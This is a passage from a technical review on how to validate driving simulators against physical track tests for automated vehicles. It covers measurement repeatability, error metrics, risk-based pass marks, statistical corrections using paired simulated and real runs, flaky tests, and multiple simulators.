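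Repeating a measurement helps show how large these effects are, but the way it is repeated matters. In *Making Automotive Radar Sensor Validation Measurements Comparable*, Elster, Staab and Peters (2023) distinguish repeatability, the variation when nothing changes between runs, from reproducibility, the variation when somebody takes the set-up apart and rebuilds it. They reviewed ten earlier radar measurement campaigns and found that three used only one run per scenario.

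Elster reports that five consecutive measurements of a metal reflector were nearly identical in received power, but the number of objects and surfaces the radar detected varied by up to 11.9%. Dismantling the set-up and rebuilding it the next day raised the typical deviation in power by 0.25 decibels, or about 6%, mainly because the radar no longer pointed in quite the same direction. Rain shifted the typical power by 1 decibel, or about 26%. A radar model that agrees with one day's dry measurements to within 2% is therefore matching details that would differ on another day.

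Many test centres simulate rain by spraying water from nozzles over a real test lane, because they can't get real rain on demand. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this simulated rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m, with the system set to drizzle throughout. Average rainfall along different straight paths through the area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, so a car could have driven through more than twice as much rain by moving about a metre to the side.

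The artificial rain also had too many small, slow drops. Xia and colleagues scored each path by how closely the sizes and speeds of its drops matched more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. They also tested how well a lidar, which scans its surroundings with laser light, detected a dummy 20 m away, and compared the results with 728 sets of measurements in real rain. No path was best on every measure. The two wettest paths had the least realistic drops, and on the path with the most realistic drops, the lidar received far more reflections from the dummy than it would in comparable natural rain.

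The team recommends two compromise paths, which it rates as equivalent to 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm of natural rain per hour. These margins are less precise than they look, because they are standard errors enlarged by factors the team chose, and they don't cover other days or facilities. The team also didn't measure the rain along the second path directly. It interpolated between the two neighbouring paths, which smooths out peaks and makes the rain look more even. Still, the main finding doesn't depend on those choices. Anyone who checks a computer model of rain against a test like this needs to know how much rain fell along the car's path, and the control panel setting is a poor guide to that.

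### Comparing sensors, objects and behaviour

A team can compare simulated and physical tests at the sensor, object or behaviour level. At the sensor level, it compares raw output, such as the power a radar receives or a lidar's point cloud. At the object level, it compares the lists of cars and pedestrians that the perception software produces. At the behaviour level, it compares what the car does. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues compare sensing with sensing and control with control, and don't assume that a reference with more physical parts gives stronger evidence. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) reports an experiment with a small-scale vehicle that also assesses actuation, perception and behaviour separately.

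A simulation can differ from a physical test at one level and match it at another. In *Empirical Simulation Validation*, Hungar, Temme and colleagues (2023) ran the same automated driving software in a research car and in a simulator. In one scenario, the car had to turn left while another vehicle approached from the right. The simulated and real lidar detections differed, but the car took nearly the same path and made the same decision to turn before the other vehicle arrived. Its simulated speed stayed within 1 m/s of its real speed, a limit the researchers describe as illustrative.

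That is good evidence about this turn, in which the car had plenty of time, but weaker evidence about a turn with less time, where the same differences in detection might have changed the decision. Hungar and colleagues also note that their sensor models produce too few "ghosts", objects that a lidar reports but that don't exist. A comparison of behaviour would reveal this shortage only if a ghost appeared in a track run and made the real car brake.

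In an object-level comparison, teams need to count missed and false objects as well as measure the average position error of detected objects. The average excludes missed objects because they have no position to compare. A sensor model that misses every distant pedestrian can therefore score better than one that detects them all but places some inaccurately.

At the behaviour level, some measures compare whole paths. Hungar and colleagues use the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and their dog along the other, neither turning back, this distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. It is a good measure of whether two cars took the same route, but it ignores timing, so it would be zero for a car that followed exactly the right path but crossed a junction two seconds late.

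Sensor-level comparison was the least developed of the three when Rosenberger, Wendler and colleagues reviewed it in *Towards a Generally Accepted Validation Methodology for Sensor Models* (2019). Experts still mostly judged by eye whether plots of real and simulated data were similar. Rosenberger and colleagues instead divided a car park into square cells and counted how many of the cells that contained real lidar points also contained simulated ones. The overlap decreased with distance, which suggested that the simple lidar models they tested weren't good enough for uses that need a close match far away.

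But the cells were about 10 cm wide, and the cars' recorded positions were accurate only to about 10 cm. Even a perfect lidar model would fail such a test if a parked car's recorded position was off by one cell. To avoid this, Rosenberger and colleagues suggested making cells at least ten times as large as the measurement error. The cells would then be at least about a metre wide, which would hide most of the detail a lidar can resolve.

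*A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) proposes evaluating a radar simulation at several levels, by comparing simulated with real radar data directly and by comparing the output of perception software on each. Rosenberger compared many metrics in a 2022 dissertation and preferred the area between cumulative distributions, partly because its result has the same unit as the measured quantity.

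The area metric first had to be corrected because, when two distributions don't overlap, it depends only on the distance between their averages. For example, suppose one simulator produces gaps of 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 m, and another produces 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 m. Compared with the earlier track gaps of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 m, both give an area of 1.0 m, although only the second simulator reproduces the spread of the track runs exactly.

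Rosenberger's solution, the double validation metric, combines the bias, which is the difference in averages, with the area that remains between the two distributions after shifting one by the bias. The first simulator has a bias of 1.0 m and a remaining area of 0.2 m, so both its average and its amount of variation are wrong. The second has the same bias but no remaining area, so it might need only a constant correction.

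Elster applied the metric to a radar model, using a metal reflector about 30 m from the sensor, and compared five real measurements with 15 simulations. One simulation used the measured positions and dimensions, and the other 14 each set one of seven inputs to the upper or lower end of its uncertainty range. Trying every combination would have taken 2,187 simulations. The bias at the reflector was more than 30 decibels, so the simulated and real power differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Uncertainty in the inputs shifted the result by only a few decibels and repeated measurements agreed closely, so most of the error had to come from the model. Elster attributes it to calibration and simplified signal processing.

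A common method for comparing repeated runs draws one envelope around all the distributions from the track and another around all those from the simulator, and counts only the area between the envelopes. Less precise measurements widen the envelope, so the simulator appears to agree better with them. Elster shows that this area can be zero even when the runs inside the envelopes look quite different, and therefore compares the runs pair by pair.

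### When there is only one run of each

All of this requires repeated tests, which a team often can't afford. For such cases, Reisgys and colleagues, most of them at Daimler Truck, propose a more modest check they call plausibilization. It compares one track run with one simulated run and, unlike validation as they define it, doesn't assess the uncertainty of either.

Both runs in a pair must give the same result on every pass-or-fail criterion, such as whether there was a collision and whether the system warned the driver or braked. The movements that led to those results must also be similar. The method measures this with three distances, one for the positions of the vehicle and the other road user, one for speed and one for the direction in which the vehicle points. Before calculating them, it stretches and compresses time so that matching parts of the two runs line up. This prevents a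 late start from counting as an error, but it can also hide a delay that matters.

They tried the method on driver-assistance software for trucks. In one scenario, the truck approached a stationary car at motorway speed, and the simulated run matched three of five track runs. In the other, the truck turned right across the path of a pedestrian, and the simulation matched two of three. The third didn't match because the assistance system braked in the simulation, while on the track the driver stepped in and braked instead.

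Reisgys and colleagues repeated the motorway scenario in simulation and deliberately added an error to the measured distance to the car ahead, which made the truck brake too early. Every pass or fail criterion still gave the same result as on the track in all five comparisons, so they would have accepted a simulation with a faulty sensor if they had compared only outcomes. Their method rejected all five pairs because the differences in position and speed between simulation and track were too large.

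They set the largest acceptable distance according to how much the track runs differed from one another. The limit on the position measure was about 2.4 for the motorway scenario and 6.7 for the turn, so it was more lenient for the turn, which had fewer and more varied track runs. They acknowledge that choosing the criteria, distances and limits takes a good deal of expert judgement and may introduce bias.

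## How small a difference is small enough

A limit based on the spread of the track runs, like the one Reisgys and colleagues used, shows whether a simulated run falls within the variation between track runs, but not whether the remaining difference matters. To find that out, a team can work out the largest error that would not change the decision the test is meant to inform.

### Working back from a safety margin

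Whether a simulator is accurate enough for a test depends on how far the simulated result is from the pass limit. Suppose a car must stay at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian, and track tests have shown that the simulator overstates the gap by up to 0.6 m. If the simulated gap is 2.0 m, the real one should be at least 1.4 m, so the simulation supports a pass. If the simulated gap is 1.0 m, the real one could be as small as 0.4 m, so the simulation doesn't support a pass, even though the simulated gap is twice the required distance.

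With a required gap *r* and a largest overstatement *e*, a simulated gap *g* supports a pass only if

g − e ≥ r

Here the simulated gap *g* has to be at least 1.1 m. Rearranging the inequality gives an acceptance criterion for the simulator, *e* ≤ *g* − *r*. The tolerable error is the margin by which the simulated car passes, which is 1.5 m when *g* is 2.0 m and 0.5 m when *g* is 1.0 m. The team doesn't know this margin before it runs the simulation, but it can commit to the rule in advance.

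To support a fail, the team needs to know how much the simulator can understate gaps. If it understates them by at most 0.2 m, a simulated gap below 0.3 m means that the real car fails too. With a simulated gap from 0.3 m up to 1.1 m, the real car could pass or fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving such verdicts unresolved and using them to decide where to take more measurements, improve a model or test physically. For the simulated gap of 1.0 m, the team could run the test on the track or improve the simulator until it overstates gaps by no more than 0.5 m.

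This reasoning depends on the error never exceeding 0.6 m, but a handful of comparisons rarely includes the largest possible error. In a closed-loop test, a small error can also change what the car does. If the simulated car waits for the pedestrian and the real car goes first, the gaps may differ by metres.

The 0.5 m requirement can be badly chosen too. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn against pass marks that are too loose and scenarios that no car could handle. In one of their examples, a car reaches a green light without having to change speed and passes, but nobody can tell whether it drove well or recklessly. Even a simulator that matched the track perfectly would reproduce that uninformative pass.

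### False confidence and false alarms

When a team runs a scenario both ways, the two verdicts can combine in four ways:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | agreement | false confidence |
| **Simulated car fails** | false alarm | agreement |

A false alarm in simulation mostly wastes engineers' time, but a missed hazard can kill someone, because the failure may next appear on a public road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calls missed hazards catastrophic but says false alarms may be tolerable.

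A team can turn this difference in cost into a pass mark. Let *p* be the probability that the real car fails, given the simulated result. Accepting a simulated pass has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of false confidence, while rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Accepting is therefore cheaper only if

p < cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of false confidence)

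If accepting a wrong pass is as bad as rejecting a right one, the team should accept any pass that is more likely right than wrong. If it is 99 times as bad, the team should accept a pass only when *p*, the probability that the pass is wrong, is below 1%.

Suppose the simulator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the team knows nothing else about the real gap. If a wrong pass is as bad as a wrong fail, the pass mark is a simulated gap of 0.5 m. If a wrong pass is 99 times as bad, the pass mark rises to 1.2 m, because a normally distributed error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations only 1% of the time. Any pass mark implies that some number of wasted days is as bad as one injured pedestrian, though few teams would want to write that number down.

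A stricter pass mark produces more false alarms. A car with a real gap of 0.9 m passes comfortably on the track, but in the simulator its gap would fall below the 0.5 m mark 9% of the time and below the 1.2 m mark 84% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that stricter criteria may be appropriate when false confidence is the more serious error, but they want evaluators to report the extra false alarms.

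Which simulator errors are dangerous depends on the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses emergency braking systems that brake for no reason, which is a hazard because the car behind may not stop in time. In a test for that hazard, a simulator that produces too few ghost objects gives false confidence. Engineers who respond to false alarms by making the car brake more readily may also cause the unnecessary braking that this test is meant to detect.

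### Letting the risk set the strictness

Engineers who model medical devices have a standard procedure for weighing these things, ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain how it works. The user first states the question that the model should help answer, and then the context of use, meaning the model's role in answering it and the other evidence available. Next comes the model risk, which combines two things:

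- **Model influence** is how much the model contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how much harm would follow if the decision were wrong.

The greater the model risk, the more evidence the user needs that the model is credible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of risk-informed framework in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In a slide presentation, FDA staff also advise manufacturers to consider both how likely and how severe the harm is.

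In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied the standard to two uses of one model. The model predicts how the titanium plates that hold broken ribs together behave when bent. In one use, it was the only evidence that adding screw holes doesn't weaken a plate. In the other, it supplemented physical tests of plates with new shapes. A wrong decision would do the same harm in either use, but the first was riskier because the model, as the only evidence, had more influence on the decision. Park and Lee checked the model for both uses at the level the riskier one required, and varied only the error they allowed. For the supplementary use they allowed 10%, and the model stayed within it.

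The stand-alone use is harder to judge. The model predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but validation had shown agreement with physical tests only to within 5%. Such a small predicted difference is believable only if the model's errors are almost the same for both designs, so that they cancel out. Park and Lee did not test the plates with extra holes, and they acknowledge that physical tests would complement the simulation evidence. A team that compares two versions of its driving software in one simulator relies on the same cancellation.

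For the pedestrian test, with its standard deviation of 0.3 m, weighing the risk could lead to pass marks like these:

| Use of the simulated result | Model influence | Harm if wrong | Tolerated chance that the real car fails | Simulated gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which track tests to run first | low | a badly planned track day | 10% | 0.9 m |
| Skipping a track test before trials with a safety driver | high | possibly an injury | 1% | 1.2 m |
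| Releasing the car without further tests | high | possibly a death | 0.1% | 1.4 m |

The percentages are illustrative, and V&V 40 would not supply them. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the standard helps users decide how rigorous their checks must be but does not give step-by-step instructions for performing them. A team can use it to explain why one use needs a stricter limit than another, but the team still has to justify the number. The last row is the least trustworthy because it assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution more than three standard deviations from the average, and the team would need thousands of comparisons to check that.

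### What 30 agreements show

Suppose the team runs 30 different scenarios both in the simulator and on the track, and the two verdicts agree every time. If the verdicts disagree in a share *p* of such scenarios, the chance of 30 agreements in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 9.5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below about 10%. With one disagreement among the 30, the limit would be about 15%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 agreements in a row, and to show that it is below 0.1%, 2,995.

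Even the 10% figure is too optimistic if false confidence is the main worry. Suppose the real car failed three of the 30 tests and the simulator reproduced all three failures. A simulator that misses 63% of real failures would still reproduce all three about 5% of the time. The car passed the other 27 tests both in reality and in simulation, so those tests give no information about how many real failures the simulator misses.

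The same calculation gives the 450 million kilometres that a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash. At 95% confidence, the required distance or number of tests is about three divided by the tolerable rate. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, applies this rule to emergency braking. In the standard's example, a system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

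The calculation applies only to scenarios like those in the sample, and only if each test adds independent evidence. Thirty daytime tests on a dry track can't be used to put a bound on the disagreement rate at night in the rain. Thirty repeats of one scenario mostly show how repeatable that scenario is.

Comparing simulator and track in only the hardest scenarios may miss disagreements in easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that most could pass a critical test and still fail a less critical one. They were studying driving systems rather than simulators, but if a car's behaviour doesn't improve steadily as the task gets easier, there is little reason to expect the agreement between simulator and track to improve steadily either.

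A team can also compare failure rates instead of individual verdicts. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if, with a chosen confidence, its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the real one. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The 1.15-point difference is within the tolerance, but with samples this small the confidence is only 83%, so they would not accept the simulator.

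Next, the example's team doubles the simulations to 4,000 and gets 102 near misses, which raises the confidence to 91%. Most of that rise is luck, because the simulated failure rate happened to move closer to the real one. If it had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have reached only about 84%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, and more simulation can't reduce it. The simulator passes only after the team improves it.

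Zhao and colleagues point out that two similar failure rates can come from very different failures. They also want to adapt the method so that it treats false confidence more strictly than false alarms. This matters in their example because the simulator shows fewer near misses than the road, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

### Correcting simulated results instead of approving the simulator

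A team that only needs an average, such as the average smallest gap across all the scenarios a car will meet, can use an imperfect simulator without first deciding whether it passes. The team runs a modest number of scenarios both in real tests and in simulation, and many more only in simulation. It then uses the paired results to correct the simulated average. Statisticians call this the method of control variates.

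Suppose the smallest gap averages 2.0 m in 100 track tests and 2.6 m in simulations of the same 100 scenarios. In 10,000 further simulated scenarios, it averages 2.4 m. The simulator overstates the gap by 0.6 m on average, so the corrected estimate is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 m. The corrected estimate is lower than the track average because the 100 track scenarios happened to be slightly easier than usual, which we can tell only by comparing them with the larger simulated set.

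In general, let F be the physical result of a scenario and G the simulated one. With *n* pairs, the estimate is

estimate = F̄ + β (Ḡ_all − Ḡ_paired)

Here F̄ is the average physical result, Ḡ_paired is the average of its simulated counterparts and Ḡ_all is the average of the large simulated set. The number β sets how strongly the simulated results count, and in the example it was 1. If the simulated set is so large that its average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

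Var = (1/*n*) (σ_F² − 2βρσ_Fσ_G + β²σ_G²)

where σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations of the two kinds of result and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when β = ρσ_F/σ_G, and inserting that value gives

Var = (σ_F²/*n*) (1 − ρ²)

The estimate from physical tests alone would have a variance of σ_F²/*n*, and adding the simulations multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 0.51. The confidence interval shrinks to about 71% of its original width, or the team can get the original precision from 51 paired tests instead of 100 physical ones. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 0.19, but at 0.3 it is 0.91, so the simulations are hardly worth running.

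The constant offset that correlation ignores does no harm here, since the paired tests measure it and remove it.

The result assumes that the scenarios in both sets are independent samples of the driving that the team wants to judge, so a collection of especially interesting cases would need reweighting. The team also has to estimate ρ and β from the pairs, which is unreliable when there are few of them. With a limited number *k* of additional simulations, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*). For 100 pairs, 400 additional simulations and a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 0.61 instead of 0.51.

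*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real driving logs, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For intersections, with 138 pairs and 781 additional simulations, the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 82.9%. By the paper's calculation, matching this precision with road data alone would have taken 807 real samples. For curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations, the variance fell by 69.5%.

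These are favourable conditions, with correlations above 0.9. The same team tested how accurately a four-legged robot follows speed commands. The correlation between simulator and reality was only 0.07, and the plain method reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to about 0.6. The variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the pairs used for training could no longer be used for the estimate.

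*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, SureSim, to robot arms that pick up objects. With 60 pairs, SureSim saved more than 25% of the physical trials at a correlation of 0.72, more than 20% at 0.59, and none at −0.05. The formula predicts a saving of about half at 0.72. SureSim saves less partly because it fixes β at 1, and partly because its confidence intervals are wider so that they are valid even for small samples.

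Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals like those in *Sim2Val* can contain the true average less often than stated when there are few pairs. They checked this by treating one simulator setting as reality, which let them estimate the true average from separate runs. Adding more simulations sometimes made the intervals less reliable, apparently because they became too narrow for so few pairs.

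Both methods need data from the same scenario in simulation and reality, which teams often don't have. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to predict results from features of the scenario. The training data can come from another country or from older software, as long as the final correction uses data from the conditions in question. One experiment estimated the average prediction error in Germany of driving software trained in the United States, and using older US results reduced the estimate's variance by 15–20%. Another assessed the newest version of a driving program, and using results from five earlier versions reduced the variance by 38.4%. But one experiment compared planned paths with recordings and the other used closed-loop simulation as a stand-in for reality, so neither measured a real car under the software's control.

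### Failures that nobody has seen on the track

All three methods estimate averages, and an average can hide the cases that matter most. At the intersections in *Sim2Val*, the corrected average distance to the nearest vehicle was 9.6 m, which doesn't measure how often the car came within half a metre. Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work, as does *X4Val*.

A failure rate is also an average, so a team could try to estimate it in the same way. Suppose the real car fails in one scenario in 1,000. A set of 100 paired tests will then contain no real failure about 90% of the time. If every physical test is a pass, the physical results don't vary, so the estimated β is zero and the formula returns a failure rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty. If β is instead fixed at 1 and the paired simulations also contain no failures, the estimate is the simulator's own failure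 rate, with no correction from the pairs. A valid interval has to stay wide, because 100 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

Measuring the gap instead of counting failures helps because every test then provides some information. But to draw conclusions about collisions from gaps of two metres, the team has to assume that the simulator's errors are similar in both cases. That assumption is doubtful if the collisions happen because the car fails to detect something. Zhao and colleagues conclude that showing that a simulator is faithful for rare failures also requires evidence about its physical models and how well it was developed. They propose combining this evidence with test results in a Bayesian argument, but have not yet worked out the argument.

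## Whether simulated verdicts hold in physical tests

Researchers compare simulated and physical signals far more often than they compare verdicts. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. The most common measures were of sensor data or perception (107 studies) and driving behaviour (96). Only 26 studies reported a collision rate, and eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate.

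Of the 61 studies with more than one kind of measure, three covered sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Even a study that covers all four may not show which errors lead to wrong verdicts, because finding two differences in one experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Suppose a simulated lidar returns 5% fewer points than the real one, and the simulated car starts braking 0.3 seconds late. The cause may be the lidar or a delay in the link between the simulator and the driving software. To find out, the team would have to correct the lidar alone and run the test again.

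Even if the lidar is the cause, the delay changes the verdict only if the car would otherwise have passed by a small margin. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain from discrepancy to behaviour to verdict, and want researchers to test every link in one experiment. Readers can't tell from their data how many of the 235 studies did so.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

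*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment with a full-size car. The researchers used simulation to choose tests for a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and then checked on a track whether the simulated verdicts held. In the tests, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, pausing partway. The simulator contained a detailed copy of the test site in California, built from lidar and camera recordings.

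Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 variants, which differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's, and 2% of the variants were unsafe. The team then tested seven variants on the track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two had been comfortably safe. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and the runs took another half day.

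| | Unsafe track runs | Safe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation (2 variants) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation (5 variants) | 1 | 14 |

The simulated verdict held in 19 of 23 physical runs. It held more often for passes (14 of 15) than for failures (5 of 8), and one of the five confirmed failures was a collision. In the one run that passed in simulation but failed in the physical test, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

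The sample is too small and too carefully chosen to give a general rate of wrong passes. The 15 runs of simulated passes came from only five variants, so they weren't independent. Even if they had been, the true share of wrong passes could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

The four mismatches are also weak evidence of simulator error, because three variants produced both safe and unsafe runs on the track. One of them was unsafe in two runs out of four, so any single verdict would have been wrong twice. Across the three variants, four mismatches were unavoidable, so a simulator that gives one verdict per variant could have matched at most 19 of the 23 runs. Some of the variation may have come from the staging, since a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

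The distances agreed much less well than the verdicts. In one variant the simulated gap was 4.78 m, while the real gap ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. The real gap was larger in 17 of the 23 runs, so the simulation mostly erred on the cautious side. Some of this is to be expected for the two unsafe variants, because the team picked them from the worst 2% of simulated results, and a result that is extreme in one run is often milder in the next.

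To separate simulator errors from staging errors, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and used them to simulate each run five more times. They measured the worst deviation between paths, counting one metre or one second as one unit. The real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 units apart on average, and the five simulations of each run, which should have been identical, differed from one another by 1 to 4 units. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly reproduce the effect of a slight slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator alone wasn't accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

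The researchers also examined why the real car had failed. Before the collision, Apollo had not detected the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so a simulated failure may have had a different cause from the real one it matched.

Another car with the same software might share the planning fault, but it would have different sensors, brakes and computing delays. The experiment also covers only one junction and one version of Apollo, from January 2019. The 93% figure for safe runs therefore can't be applied to another vehicle.

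The later comparisons by Hungar et al. and Reisgys et al., which used full-size vehicles, are just as narrow. In both, the simulated and physical outcomes matched even when the simulated sensor data were inaccurate. Even a poor simulator can produce the right verdict when a vehicle passes or fails by a wide margin, so matching verdicts in borderline scenarios are better evidence.

### Scaled cars

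Model cars are cheap to crash, so researchers can run many more physical tests with them than with full-size cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered the car from its camera images.

All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, so the researchers made the task harder by altering the images. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to make the network steer the wrong way. They ran one lap per combination in each world, for a total of 642 laps. They scored the severity of each lap based on whether the car left the road, whether it recovered and how early it failed.

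| Change to the images | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (285 combinations) | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial attacks (36 combinations) | 56% | 44% | 0% |

The simulator's verdicts were thus more often too lenient than too strict for corrupted images, but never too lenient for attacks. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes the attacks less effective. A team that tested the simulator only with attacks would have concluded that its errors are conservative.

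Stocco and colleagues then looked at 86 combinations that the car had completed without failure in simulation, and found that 25 (29%) failed on the real track. Comparing steering commands would not have predicted these failures, because in normal driving their distributions were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real track. The car's position in the lane did differ.

The study's design makes it hard to attribute all of this to the simulator. The researchers trained each network separately for each world, on laps driven there, so the simulated and real cars ran slightly different software. They also drove each combination only once per world, which is too few runs to tell a lasting difference from chance.

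The study offers a way to choose which simulated passes to check physically. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it and seeing how much its steering varied. If they had physically tested only the combinations with above-median uncertainty, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 tests, saved about 13 hours and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They report the loss as 5%, which is the four missed failures divided by all 86 tests, but those four are 16% of the real failures. In all four, the car left the track and didn't recover.

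Lambertenghi's 2025 experiment with a small-scale vehicle comes closer to tracing the causal chain, because it replaced simulated parts with real ones step by step. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles in four set-ups:

- Everything was simulated.
- A real car drove around a room but received simulated images.
- A real car received real images with virtual obstacles added, which engineers call mixed reality.
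- Everything was real.

The experiment tested two driving systems, one a single network and the other built from separate modules, in hundreds of runs across two rooms. The driving software always ran on the same workstation so that differences in computing speed would not affect the comparison.

Errors in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than errors in how it moved. Using a real car therefore helped less than giving it real images. Only mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures, but it had an advantage because almost everything except the added obstacles was already real.

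The ranking of the two kinds of error may not apply to full-size cars. A small car moving slowly on an indoor floor puts little demand on its tyres and brakes, so a simple model of its motion may be good enough. In Karadag's fastest pedestrian test, which used a full-size car, the vehicle model caused most of the position error. The method is more likely to transfer than the ranking, because a team can replace simulated parts one at a time in any vehicle.

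### When identical runs give different verdicts

Fremont and colleagues' repeated simulations differed even though the simulator itself was deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same output). They traced the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator, which didn't keep the two synchronized. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names further causes of such variation, including physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes.

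Estimates of how many simulated driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a more recent study by Osikowicz and colleagues, which found that a third of the scenarios they ran in the simulator CARLA were potentially flaky. The simulators and definitions differ, so the two figures don't show that flakiness has become more common.

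Flakiness makes a comparison of single runs misleading. Suppose a car fails a scenario with probability *p*, both on the track and in a perfectly accurate simulator. One run of each will give different verdicts with probability

2p(1 − p)

If the car has a 30% chance of failing any run, both in simulation and in physical tests, the two verdicts will differ 42% of the time even if nothing is wrong with the simulator. A few repeat runs can also miss a failure. This car would pass five runs in a row 17% of the time, and if it failed only one run in ten, the team would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Near the pass limit, comparing failure rates in simulation and physical tests makes more sense than comparing two verdicts.

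Some researchers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did when it built its dataset. That is reasonable for training a program to select tests, but in a validation it would remove many of the borderline cases and make the simulator look more reliable than it is. Fremont and colleagues point out that widely varying results may also mean the driving software is too sensitive to small changes, a fault engineers would want to find before the car reaches a road.

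Forcing every run to be identical has a similar drawback. It helps engineers reproduce a failure and find its cause, but it also shows only one of several possible outcomes, which may be a pass even though others are failures.

### Should a team run two simulators?

A team without enough track time can run its tests in a second simulator, but the results often differ. Stocco and colleagues note that Borg and colleagues reported low agreement between two simulators in 2020 but did not compare either with a physical test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system tested on a 70 m road with three bends. The system stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

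MultiSim searches for roads on which a driving system fails in two simulators at once. It was tested on three lane-keeping systems, and a failure counted as valid if it occurred in all three simulators used in the study. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An earlier method, digital siblings, which searches two simulators separately and then merges the results, reached 65%.

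These figures show that MultiSim filters out failures peculiar to one simulator, so engineers don't have to investigate them. But no physical car was tested, so the figures can't establish whether the remaining failures would occur on a road. The evaluation of digital siblings used a separate reference, a digital twin of a scaled car. The two simulators together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone, but the twin is also a simulation.

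Two simulators may also share an error, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Udacity's and Donkey's simulators, for example, both use the Unity game engine. Even simulators with different engines could use the same inaccurate map or both leave out the spray behind a lorry. Lambertenghi and colleagues raise the same objection and want tool developers to document what their simulators have in common.

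How much a second simulator helps depends on the overlap in errors and on what the team does when the verdicts differ. Suppose each simulator misses 20% of the failures that a real car would have. The team can count a test as failed if either simulator reports a failure, or only if both do:

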